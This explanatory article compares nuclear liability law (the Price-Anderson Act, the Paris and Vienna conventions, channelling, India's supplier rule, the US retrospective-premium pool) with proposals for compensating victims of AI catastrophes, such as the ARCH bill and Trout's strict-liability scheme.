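# Nuclear liability pools and conventions as models for AI catastrophe funds

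## How nuclear liability law began and what problem it solves

Nuclear liability law is the body of national statutes and treaties that settles who pays when an accident at a nuclear installation harms people outside it, how much they owe, and where the money comes from. The United States passed the first such statute, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957, and most countries with nuclear power now have something similar. These laws usually make the operator, the company licensed to run the installation, responsible for paying even if nobody was careless. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and in most countries owes no more than a fixed maximum. Public money is often available if the operator's money is not enough. Some writers on AI policy now study these arrangements as a possible model for compensating victims of an AI catastrophe.

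### Why ordinary lawsuits fail for rare catastrophes

In an ordinary injury case, the victim sues, proves the defendant's fault and the loss, and collects from the defendant or its insurer. This process works reasonably well for car crashes, but it can fail at every step after a rare and very large disaster.

Collecting damages is the biggest problem. A court award is worth only what the defendant can pay, and lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the harm exceeds its assets and insurance combined. Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion, has no insurance, and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than $10 billion, so it expects to pay only $10 million a year. The other $90 million of expected harm falls on potential victims, or on taxpayers if the government steps in. That $90 million is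 an implicit subsidy to the firm, because other people bear the risk without being paid for it.

Victims of an accident at such a firm would collect at most ten cents on the dollar, and the firm has too little reason to be careful. A safety system that costs $30 million a year and removes the danger entirely would be worth $100 million a year to society, but shareholders would be spending $30 million to save $10 million. Raising the damages would not help, because the firm can lose no more than $10 billion.

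Compulsory insurance can make a firm pay for the risk it creates, but only if insurers can estimate that risk. If the law required a firm to carry $100 billion of cover, and insurers knew that the chance of a full payout was one in a thousand each year, the premium would be roughly $100 million a year plus the insurers' costs. Insurers estimate such odds from past losses. A motor insurer sees thousands of crashes a year, but if each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic accident each year, a fleet of a hundred would suffer one about every 10,000 years, which is too rare for insurers to collect useful data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, told Congress in its 2021 report that insurers of nuclear risk faced a possible catastrophic loss with little basis for predicting it, very few reactors over which to spread the risk, and little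 premium income to set against it.

Claimants may also struggle to prove their case. A cancer caused by radiation may appear decades after the exposure and look like any other cancer. The claimant may also have to show who was careless inside a plant that several companies designed, built and supplied. In the 1960s many American states still required proof of fault for nuclear claims. Congress dealt with this in 1966, nine years after the original Act, by making defendants give up many of their defences after a severe release. According to the NRC, claimants would then need to show only their injury or damage, the amount of the loss, and a causal link to the radioactive material. The causal link can still be very hard to show.

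### How the Price-Anderson Act came about

Until 1954 the American government owned every reactor in the country and carried the risk itself. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened the business to private companies. At the hearings Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned that a major accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. Congress put the matter off, since no private reactor would run for years.

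In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the new nuclear industry, gave ten insurance executives access to its records. They concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything then known in industry. No single company could cover it, nor could several of the largest together, so the insurers formed pools, groups of companies that jointly cover a risk. By May 1956 there were three pools, which together could offer about $60 million to $65 million of cover for each installation. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

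The insurers knew little about the risk, and they more or less admitted that they were charging for that uncertainty. In February 1957 the pools quoted a yearly premium of $250,000 for the Dresden plant that General Electric was building in Illinois for the utility Commonwealth Edison. If that bought the full $60 million of coverage, the insurers would break even with one total loss every 240 years, far more often than any expert expected a catastrophe. They also promised to return a large part of the premiums after ten years if losses stayed low.

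The manufacturers and utilities wanted protection above the $60 million. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, had said in 1955 that lack of insurance would not delay its reactor. But by March 1956 its president said the company would build the plant but not fuel it until someone solved the problem. A year later McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if no law passed in that session, and that all its civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to halt work if it lacked liability protection.

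This testimony is open to question because the witnesses had an obvious interest in free or cheap cover. In January 1956 a panel appointed by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that the industry had two or three years before insurance problems would delay it, and called a federal programme a threat to private enterprise. That summer the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, reported private assurances from companies that a delay in the bill would not slow their reactors. Still, General Electric had written a way out into its contracts, which is better evidence than testimony. The NRC accepts that suppliers and power companies would probably have stayed out without some limit on liability, though this was never tested because Congress passed the law.

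Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who had once owned an insurance agency, and Representative Melvin Price of Illinois sponsored the bill. It proposed that the government indemnify reactor owners, reimbursing them for up to $500 million in damages owed to the public beyond what private insurance covered. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested that figure without any analysis, because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. The AEC's staff had wanted no limit, arguing that any number would be arbitrary and might leave the public undercompensated. But in May 1956 AEC commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, estimated the worst property damage from a fairly small reactor at $50 million to $200 million, and Anderson took this as support for his ceiling. A month later the AEC sent the committee a revised estimate of up to $900 million for a plant of Dresden's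 size, but the ceiling stayed at $500 million.

The bill then stalled in a party fight over whether the government should build reactors itself, and it died when the 1956 session ended. The delay gave the AEC time to commission a proper accident study from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, soon became known by its document number, WASH-740. WASH-740 analyzed three accidents of increasing severity at a hypothetical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about thirty miles from a large city. In the worst, half of the radioactive fission products escaped into the air. It estimated that, depending on the weather, this accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage.

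The study was much weaker on likelihood. Some of the experts consulted refused to give a number. Those who did put the odds of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Multiplying those odds by $7 billion gives an expected annual loss per reactor of anywhere from $7 to $70,000, a range too wide to set a premium. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the AEC's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability. According to the American Nuclear Society, when Brookhaven's researchers updated the study in the 1960s, they estimated even worse consequences, simply because reactors had grown.

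Both sides cited WASH-740, which reached the Joint Committee in March 1957. Strauss used it to argue that a major accident was very unlikely but that the country still needed the law. Representative Chet Holifield of California, the committee's only dissenter, pointed to its $7 billion damage estimate. In 1956 he had argued that the bill would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety, an early statement of the moral hazard objection that people take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. The House had trouble keeping a quorum for the debate and passed the bill on a voice vote. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957.

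Under the original arrangement, the owner of a large reactor bought $60 million of insurance, the most that the pools would sell, and the government paid for up to $500 million of damage beyond that. The NRC confirms the resulting limit of $560 million for any one accident, about $5 billion in 2019 money. Public money made up 89 per cent of the total. Above $560 million nobody owed anything, though Congress could vote more. If the worst accident described in WASH-740 had happened, the $560 million would have covered 8 per cent of the property damage, before any payment for deaths and injuries.

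The NRC says the Act was meant to guarantee money for the public and to remove a deterrent to private investment. Most of the early discussion was about protecting companies, and the public's claim to compensation gained equal weight only after lawyers at Columbia University argued for it in a report of March 1956. The Act did not solve the judgment-proof problem as economists would define it. Victims could count on $560 million even though the company responsible might have had far less, but the operator was not liable for anything beyond its insurance, so it had less reason to prevent the largest accidents. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with contributions that every operator of a large reactor must make after an accident at any one of them, and the total now stands at about $16 billion.

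### From one statute to a family of treaties

Other countries had the same insurance problem, and in Europe a cloud from one country's reactor could easily cross into another. The NRC traces the Paris and Vienna conventions of the early 1960s back to Price-Anderson. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a factsheet from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, sets out what the treaties have in common:

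- Liability is strict, which means that the operator must pay whether or not it was careless. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their loss.
- All liability goes to the operator, so victims cannot sue its suppliers. The term for this is channelling.
- A country may set a liability cap, a legal maximum on what the operator owes for one accident, but not below the treaty's minimum. Germany, Japan and Switzerland set no cap.
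- The operator must hold insurance or other approved security.
- Claims expire, after ten years under the older rules and after thirty for bodily injury under the newer ones.
- In principle the courts of the country where the accident happened hear all the claims, and they must treat foreign victims like their own citizens.

Some treaties also provide public money for losses above what the operator must cover. Several of them state their amounts in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. According to WNTI, China, South Korea and South Africa have joined none of these treaties but have written similar principles into their own laws.

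| Adopted | Instrument | What it does | Current status and members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Price-Anderson Act | Sets the American scheme | United States; new reactors can join until 31 December 2065 |
| 1960 | Paris Convention | Sets common rules, mainly for Western Europe | 16 states |
| 1963 | Brussels Supplementary Convention | Adds public money to the Paris rules | Open only to Paris states |
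| 1963 | Vienna Convention | Sets similar rules for states worldwide | 48 states in January 2026 |
| 1988 | Joint Protocol | Links Paris states with Vienna states | States from both groups; Zimbabwe joined in 2023 |
| 1997 | Revised Vienna Convention | Raises the minimum sum and extends time limits | A separate treaty, optional for Vienna states |
| 1997 | Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) | Adds an international layer of money | In force since 15 April 2015; 11 states in January 2023, and the United Kingdom since 2026 |
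| 2004 | Protocols to the Paris and Brussels conventions | Raise the sums available to victims | In force since 1 January 2022; all 16 Paris states have joined the Paris protocol |

The American expiry date and the CSC's starting date come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Reactors already covered by the scheme stay covered for as long as they run, so the 2065 deadline applies only to new ones. The adoption dates for the Paris treaty come from *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, published by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), and the number of parties comes from NEA (2020). This law can be slow to change. The 2004 protocols took almost eighteen years to come into force, according to the NEA's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021).

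Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026) gives the Vienna count, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Joint Protocol relating to the application of the Vienna Convention* records Zimbabwe's accession. For the CSC, the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* counted 11 members in January 2023, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's register (IAEA 2026) records Britain's entry on 1 January 2026. The overlapping memberships matter because a victim can rely on these rules only if a treaty connects the victim's country with the country of the accident.

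### Why the precedent interests people who write about AI

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could plausibly cause more harm than it could pay for. The field has no record of catastrophic losses, and its systems' failures are hard to trace. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on responsible AI has focused on preventing harm and much less on who pays afterwards, especially when the harm crosses borders. Tran therefore looks at nuclear liability, vaccine injury schemes, financial crises and international pollution for principles that might transfer, such as strict liability and pooled compensation. The paper also gives a good reason for caution about the nuclear model, because it classes a reactor accident as a risk of low complexity, though with long-lasting effects, whereas AI harms range from a chatbot's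 false statement about one person to slow damage across whole societies. On that view, the nuclear model should best fit AI disasters with an identifiable source and victims. Tran also asks why the public should underwrite a private technology where it does not clearly provide a public good.

Nuclear law arranges in advance to compensate the public for harm, but people receive money only if an accident happens and they suffer loss. Paying them for bearing the risk would be a different policy. In the example of the $10 billion firm, $90 million of expected harm a year falls on other people. If those people were a million neighbours, each would receive $90 a year, whether or not an accident happened. The firm would then face the full cost of its risk, but there would be no reserve for a disaster unless the neighbours saved the money.

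In 1956, as officials designed Price-Anderson, the Bureau of the Budget insisted that the government's indemnity had a monetary value and that reactor owners should pay a fee for it. The fee compensated the government for carrying the risk of up to $500 million in damages beyond what insurance covered. People living near the plants carried the risk of damages above $560 million, but a household that lived beside the Dresden plant for decades without an accident received nothing for carrying that risk.

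## Making one party liable for the whole accident

The operator's liability in nuclear law is usually exclusive as well as strict, which means that victims can claim from nobody else. A law could have one without the other, for example by making every company involved in an accident strictly liable. Most proposals for AI include strict liability, but they differ on exclusivity.

### Legal and economic channelling

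Suppose a cooling valve with a hidden flaw fails at a reactor, and radiation contaminates a nearby town. Under ordinary product liability law, the townspeople could sue the company that made the valve. The Paris Convention blocks that suit, so they can claim only from the operator, or directly from its insurer where national law allows. The Vienna Convention takes the same approach, which lawyers call legal channelling. According to the official commentary published by the NEA, the operator is the company the public authority has designated, normally the licence holder, and courts must accept the designation.

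The operator usually can't recover the compensation it pays from the valve maker either. It can recover money from an individual who meant to cause the damage, though not from that person's employer, and from a company that agreed in a contract to reimburse it. The operator owes nothing under general injury law for the same accident, so victims can't avoid the treaty by suing it for negligence.

The United States uses economic channelling. The townspeople could sue the valve maker under state law, but the operator's cover would pay. The federal rules, in the eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, include a standard insurance policy that covers the operator and "any other person or organization" legally responsible for the damage, except the federal government. The insurers would defend the valve maker and pay on its behalf. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's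 *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, also sets one limit on what all the protected companies owe together, so victims can't increase the total available by suing a second company. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Inquiry on Preparation of Report to Congress* (2021) describes similar "omnibus coverage" for contractors at the government's own nuclear sites.

For the valve maker, the financial result is nearly the same under both systems. But in America it can still be sued, and it depends on someone else's insurance to cover any damages it owes.

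### What victims must prove

Under the Paris Convention, claimants must show that they suffered damage of a kind the treaty covers, and that a nuclear incident at the installation, or involving material from it, caused the damage. Some rules make this proof easier. A country may treat several reactors on one site as a single installation, so victims don't have to find out which one leaked. If a nuclear incident and an ordinary accident together cause damage that nobody can reasonably separate, all of it counts as nuclear damage.

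The operator has few defences. It owes nothing for an accident directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. If national law allows, a court may also reduce or refuse payment to a victim whose gross negligence or deliberate act contributed to the damage. Earthquakes, floods and theft are not defences. According to the NEA's commentary, the operator remains liable for material that someone has stolen from its plant, or that it has lost or abandoned.

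The treaty allows thirty years from the accident to claim for death or injury, and ten years from the accident for other losses. A person exposed at 20 who develops cancer at 45 can therefore still claim, but one who falls ill at 55 can't, unless the country has extended the period and arranged cover for late claims. Countries may also add a shorter deadline, of at least three years, that starts when the victim knew or should have known of both the damage and the operator responsible.

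In the United States, each state's ordinary liability rules apply by default, and these may require proof of fault. The law moves close to strict liability only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". That requires two findings, one of which is that a substantial release occurred beyond the site. A release meets this test if, for example, someone offsite receives, or is projected to receive, a dose above 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). It also meets the test if it contaminates at least 100 square metres of land above set levels.

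The second finding is substantial damage, and any of these is enough:

- Five or more people offsite die or go to hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more of damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

The dollar figures date from 1968, so inflation has made them much easier to meet. The NRC can open the question itself, or anyone affected can petition it to do so. It has 90 days to decide after publishing a notice asking for information about the event. If it neither decides nor extends the deadline, the event is not treated as extraordinary.

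A declaration triggers the waivers that the U.S. Congress introduced in 1966. Defendants can no longer argue that they were careful, that the claimant was careless, or that they have immunity as a charity or a public body. They also can't rely on a state's time limit if the claimant sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Under the 1966 wording, the protection from state time limits ended ten years after the accident, too soon for many cancers. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, describes the waivers as a type of "no-fault" coverage.

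Even under strict liability, defendants can dispute whether the release caused the injury, so a victim with a common cancer and no dose record could lose. Testimony to the United States Senate included the question of what claimants should have to prove when exposure records are inadequate.

### The argument for a single defendant

One of the three premises in the case for channelling is that it speeds up payment. The NEA warns in its commentary of "complicated and lengthy actions and counter-actions" to establish who is liable, with victims waiting while the operator blames the valve maker and the valve maker blames the steel supplier. This seems right, though each victim must still prove their loss and that the accident caused it.

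Another premise is that channelling makes better use of scarce insurance. Suppose insurers are willing to lose at most $500 million on any one accident. If the operator and four suppliers each need their own policy for the same accident, the insurers can sell each of them only $100 million of cover. A victim whose claim succeeds only against the operator then has $100 million to draw on, and the other $400 million may go unused. If only the operator can be liable, the insurers can sell it the full $500 million of cover, all of it available to victims. The commentary uses the same reasoning to explain why the operator normally can't recover from suppliers. If it could, they would all have to insure a risk that the operator's policy already covers, at extra cost and with no benefit to victims.

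The last premise is that suppliers will stay away without this protection. A company that earns $2 million on a valve has little reason to accept even a tiny chance of a billion-dollar claim. General Electric's threat to stop work on Dresden fits this reasoning, although the company was asking Congress for protection at the time.

The main objection to channelling is that suppliers who never pay have less reason to be careful. *Shared Liability* (Rathore, 2026), a critique of India's new nuclear law, argues that the old rule was an important incentive for safety because suppliers knew they were financially accountable. Defenders of channelling can reply that the operator has every reason to inspect what it buys, and can demand a right of recovery in the contract. This works for faults the operator can see, but less well for hidden flaws that only the manufacturer knows about, or when the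 manufacturer is the only seller and can refuse the clause. If the law caps the operator's own liability, the operator also has less reason to police its suppliers against the very largest accidents. Safety regulators may fill some of this gap, but suppliers would then be careful because of regulation rather than liability.

### India's supplier rule and Japan's lenders

India tested the last premise with its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010, which made the operator pay victims first, up to a cap. Section 17(b) then let the operator recover from a supplier whose act had caused the accident, for example by supplying equipment with "patent or latent defects" or substandard services. This covered the hidden flaws that contracts handle badly. Two years earlier, India had signed a nuclear agreement with the United States and won an exemption from international export controls, and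 many expected these steps to bring in Western reactors. According to Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, that didn't happen, and people have cited the liability law as a reason. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's briefing, calls supplier exposure a key factor in foreign companies' reluctance.

The briefing also describes that exposure as open-ended, even though the operator could recover only compensation it had paid and the Act capped its payments at 15 billion rupees. Section 46 let victims sue the operator under other Indian laws as well, so a supplier couldn't be sure that its liability would stay within the cap.

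The SHANTI Act, which received presidential assent on 20 December 2025, replaced the 2010 law and dropped both provisions. Operators can still recover from suppliers under a contract, or where someone caused the accident on purpose, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025*. India's foreign ministry had noted in 2015 that contracts could share liability in this way. Sharma regards both deletions as a dilution of liability. Without section 46, victims can no longer turn to other laws. The BJP, now the governing party, had joined the Left in 2010 in opposing attempts to weaken the supplier rule, according to The South First's *Modi's SHANTI bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*.

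India's experience is decent evidence that supplier liability deters sellers, but it doesn't show by how much. Until the new Act, Indian law also barred private companies from running nuclear plants and prohibited foreign direct investment in them. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* lists these restrictions as the first barrier and the liability law as the second. Parliament removed both at once, so if foreign reactors now arrive, it will be hard to say which change brought them. This history also doesn't show whether section 17(b) made any equipment safer.

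Lenders raised a similar worry in a July 2026 dispute. Japan had agreed in March to help fund a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. According to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reposts a Financial Times report, the deal stalled because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown. The US commerce department assured them verbally that they would not be, but nobody had put the promise into binding legal terms, and people familiar with the talks said doing so could take months or years.

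The standard American policy appears to protect lenders well, since a bank counts as an "other person or organization", but it pays after somebody has sued and does not stop the suit. Under legal channelling, a lender could point to a treaty article that makes the operator the only possible defendant. The Japanese worry suggests that economic channelling reassures outsiders less, even when they would end up paying the same amount.

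### Who is the operator of an AI model?

A nuclear operator is easy to identify because a government has licensed one company to run one site. With AI, one company may train a model, a second may adapt it, a third may build it into a product, and a criminal may misuse the result. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm is the more obvious defendant, and the American developer's liability is still legally unsettled.

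Under nuclear law, liability for material passes to the next operator when it takes charge of the material or accepts liability in a written contract, and earlier holders are no longer liable. To accept liability for material in transit, an operator must have a direct economic interest in it, which stops companies from shifting the risk to whichever operator has the lowest liability limit. A similar transfer rule for AI would free the company that trained a model from liability as soon as another company took it over and adapted it. Transferring liability this way is safe for reactor fuel because the next holder is normally another operator with compulsory insurance, but a ten-person startup that adapts an AI model may have little or no insurance.

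Publicly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder still. Anyone can copy them, and the developer can't take them back. The closest nuclear comparison is probably stolen or abandoned material, for which the original operator stays liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on this part of nuclear law to argue that AI companies should remain responsible when other people misuse their systems. The paper describes nuclear operators as liable for harm by third parties if security was inadequate. The Paris rule on stolen material is stricter, because the victim doesn't have to prove that security was poor.

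But a criminal who pays for a chatbot subscription hasn't stolen anything. A different nuclear rule may fit this case better. The Paris Convention excludes radioactive isotopes for uses such as medicine once they are finished and have left the plant, because they carry little risk of catastrophe and ordinary insurers cover them. Whether a released model is more like stolen fuel or a medical isotope depends on how much damage it can do.

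*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) follows the nuclear pattern closely. Frontier developers would have to buy insurance and would carry strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they were careful, but they could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it. Trout argues that the developer is usually the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and increasingly so as models act with less human direction. Making the developer's liability exclusive would also reduce litigation and let insurers commit more cover to the industry.

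The objection about suppliers also applies to an AI developer's customers. If only the developer can be liable, a bank that gives an AI agent unrestricted access to its payment system has less reason to be careful about harm to others. The developer could write a right of recovery into its contract with the bank, as nuclear operators can with their suppliers.

The second proposal, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH bill), would forbid such a clause for the liability it creates. It is a model law for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. The bill makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and voids any contract that requires others to cover that liability for them. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, the institute's July 2026 summary, explains that developers use contracts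 to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the models.

The bill makes each frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable for the full loss, with a right to recover a share from the others. The chain consists of the frontier developers that trained, modified or released the model or its predecessors. Suppose a model causes $2 billion of harm, and a court would assign 70 per cent of the responsibility to the company that trained it and 30 per cent to another frontier developer that modified it. Victims can collect the whole $2 billion from the first company, which can then reclaim $600 million from the second. If the second is bankrupt, the first company bears that $600 million loss instead of the victims. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or adaptation of them over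 the next five years.

The bill exempts deployers, cloud providers, universities and end users only from claims under the bill itself. Victims can still sue a careless deployer for negligence, so this is neither legal nor economic channelling. Deployers therefore keep a reason to be careful, but they and their insurers must still prepare for the same disaster as the developer, a duplication that nuclear law is designed to avoid.

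| | Paris Convention | United States | Trout | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom victims can sue | The operator, or its insurer in some countries | Anyone responsible under state law | The frontier developer | Frontier developers in the chain; others under existing law |
| Who pays | The operator's cover | The operator's cover | The developer's compulsory insurance | Each developer sued, which can then claim from others in the chain |
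| Is proof of fault needed? | No | Depends on the state, but not after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | No | No, for claims under the bill |
| Can contracts shift the cost? | Yes, if they say so expressly | The shared policy makes this largely unnecessary | Not specified | Not to anyone outside the frontier developers |

The definition of a frontier developer covers only companies that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that states can change. A small firm that removes the safeguards from a published model would normally fall below that threshold. Victims could then use the bill only against the original developer, and would have to sue the small firm under ordinary law.

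### What counts as an AI catastrophe, and what caused it?

A radiation release is a convenient trigger for a compensation scheme because instruments can measure it and it usually comes from a known site. The American test for an extraordinary occurrence is based on radiation doses, affected areas and dollar losses. It is harder to determine later whether the accident caused a particular patient's cancer.

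AI-enabled cyberattacks tend to reverse this. A hospital knows the day its computers failed and can add up its losses, but it may not know whether the attackers used an AI model, which one, or whether the attack would have worked without it. Strict liability doesn't help much here. The Future of Life Institute is right that victims can't inspect a developer's laboratory to prove negligence, but they may also be unable to prove that the developer's model was involved. If the attackers ran a published model on their own computers, the developer won't have records of its use either.

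AI has no unit like the rem for marking when a failure becomes serious, so both proposals use other criteria. Trout suggests that these might include money thresholds, particular technical failures, types of threat such as biological weapons, and damage to critical infrastructure. Including events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe goes further than nuclear law. The Paris Convention covers reasonable measures against a grave and imminent threat, but its drafters deliberately did not treat the threat itself as a nuclear incident. Near misses may be useful triggers for inspections or safety reports, but they are awkward triggers for compensation because nobody may have suffered a loss.

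The Future of Life Institute's bill counts only actual harm, and any one of these is enough:

- 100 deaths
- 500 substantial injuries or illnesses
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill counts deaths and injuries from one event or from twelve months of a developer's operations, and property damage over twelve months. A person injured in March may therefore not know until December whether the bill applies. Victims have six years from discovering the injury to sue, which should usually be enough time to find out. A bigger problem is that no agency decides the question once for everybody, as the NRC does for a reactor accident, so two courts could disagree about whether the same losses had passed $1 billion.

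A hypothetical case shows how these problems combine. A frontier developer publishes a model's weights. Two years later, a small security firm adapts the model to find software flaws, and criminals download the adapted version. They use it to break into billing software at forty hospitals, which together lose $1.5 billion. The billing software's maker had ignored a warning about the flaw, and several of the hospitals had no backups.

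Under the ARCH bill, the hospitals would first argue about the trigger, because their losses are mostly lost income, which may not count as property damage. They could rely on the disruption of critical infrastructure instead, although the bill doesn't define how much disruption is "significant". The developer would reply that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable, which sounds a lot like an argument about fault. The hospitals could also sue the security firm and the software company for negligence. Under Trout's proposal, if the attack counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, exclusive liability would presumably protect both companies from these claims, including the one that ignored the warning. The developer could argue that hospitals without backups had failed to limit their losses. If the criminals worked for a foreign government, an exemption for hostilities like the one in the Paris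 Convention would start another dispute.

The hospitals would also have to prove causation. The nuclear rule on mixed causes would make the developer liable for all the inseparable damage, but it applies only after someone has shown that a nuclear incident helped to cause the harm. American courts usually ask whether the defendant's contribution more likely than not made the difference. If experts put the chance that the criminals would have succeeded without the model at 40 per cent, the model probably made the difference, and the developer owes the full $1.5 billion. If they put it at 60 per cent, the developer owes nothing. A court that awarded damages in proportion to the odds would give the hospitals $900 million in the first case and $600 million in the second, but neither proposal includes such a rule.

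## How the American nuclear industry's compensation money is arranged

Victims of an American reactor accident who prove their claims collect from insurers first. If the insurance runs out, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute, even if their plants weren't involved. The two sources total about $16.3 billion, but the owners' share, 97 per cent of that, is only a promise to pay later.

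### The first $500 million

Suppose an accident at a plant with two reactors does $10 billion of damage to the surrounding area. The first $500 million comes from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides all nuclear liability insurance in the United States. The policy covers the whole site, so the second reactor doesn't increase this amount. According to the American Nuclear Society, the pool's members keep about two-thirds of the risk and pass the rest to other insurers around the world.

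The Price-Anderson Act requires operators of large reactors to carry as much insurance as private companies will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", so the requirement rises when insurers offer more. It was $60 million in 1957, $450 million until the end of 2023, and is now $500 million. After inflation, $500 million today is worth less than $60 million was in 1957, so the growth in victims' protection since then has come from other sources.

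The cover has become cheaper, though. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025. At that price, the insurers would break even if each site had a total loss about once every 450 years, compared with once every 240 years at the price they quoted for the Dresden plant.

The $500 million is a "single lifetime aggregate limit", according to American Nuclear Insurers, so payments on earlier claims could leave less for later victims. The operator's standard agreement with the NRC, in eCFR's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*, requires the operator to ask the insurers to restore the full amount. If they haven't done so within 90 days, the NRC can order the operator to find another form of security. Victims can't claim on their own policies, because ordinary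 American property and liability insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

### What every large reactor owes

After a $10 billion accident, reactor owners would pay the other $9.5 billion through contributions known as the industry layer. For each reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, the owner owes an equal share of the damage above $500 million, up to $158.0 million. This payment is called a retrospective premium. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the share would be $100 million per reactor, so a company with twenty reactors would owe $2 billion.

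Figures from the Congressional Research Service give the most that the scheme can raise for one accident:

| | Per reactor | All 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective premium | $158.0 million | $15.01 billion |
| 5 per cent surcharge | $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Insurance at the damaged site | | $0.50 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

Operators owe the surcharge only if claims and approved legal costs exceed the rest of the money.

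The NRC's 2025 count of 95 contributors consisted of 94 operating reactors and San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which closed in 1992 but still takes part. In March 2026, Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reported 95 operating reactors. If the additional reactor has joined and San Onofre has stayed, there are now 96 contributors and the total is about $16.4 billion. The power company Constellation Energy still put the limit at $16.3 billion at the end of 2025, in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to its accounts.

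Each reactor that joins or leaves the fleet changes the total compensation available by about $166 million. In January 2024, the Congressional Research Service calculated a total of $16.1 billion for 94 reactors. If the fleet shrank to 50, only about $8.8 billion would be available to victims, although an accident at one of the remaining reactors could do as much damage as before.

Congress created the industry layer in 1975 with a charge of $2 million to $5 million per reactor for each accident. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the NRC has adjusted it for inflation since then.

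### Seven years of instalments

Operators have a legal duty to pay the $15 billion, but nobody has deposited it before an accident. Lawyers would call the money pre-committed but not pre-funded. The law lets operators pay in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the whole fleet would raise about $2.3 billion a year. An operator that owed the full $158.0 million for a reactor would make six full payments and a smaller seventh.

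In the $10 billion example, each reactor would pay $24.7 million a year for four years and the last $1.2 million in the fifth. Without another source of cash, about $2.8 billion, including the insurance, would be available to victims by the end of the first year. A family that had lost its house might wait years for full compensation.

If the yearly ceiling on operators' payments leaves too little to pay valid claims, the statute requires the NRC to ask Congress for an advance or borrow the money from the Treasury, up to the amount Congress has approved. Either way, Congress has to act. The operators' later payments then repay the advance with interest, which leaves less for victims. At 4 per cent interest, seven years of full payments, totalling about $15 billion, could repay an immediate advance of about $13 billion.

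The NRC and the insurers may make small emergency payments much sooner, without asking people to sign away their right to claim more.

But the largest accidents bring a further delay. If a federal court finds that claims may exceed the liability limit, total payments can't go above 15 per cent of that limit, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's permission. The court can give permission once it has approved a plan for dividing the money, or if it decides that paying more now is unlikely to interfere with such a plan. The plan must reserve some money for injuries that have not yet appeared. This is sensible, because otherwise the first people to file could leave nothing for someone who develops cancer fifteen years later. These rules also mean that victims could wait even if the money had already been collected.

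### If an operator doesn't pay

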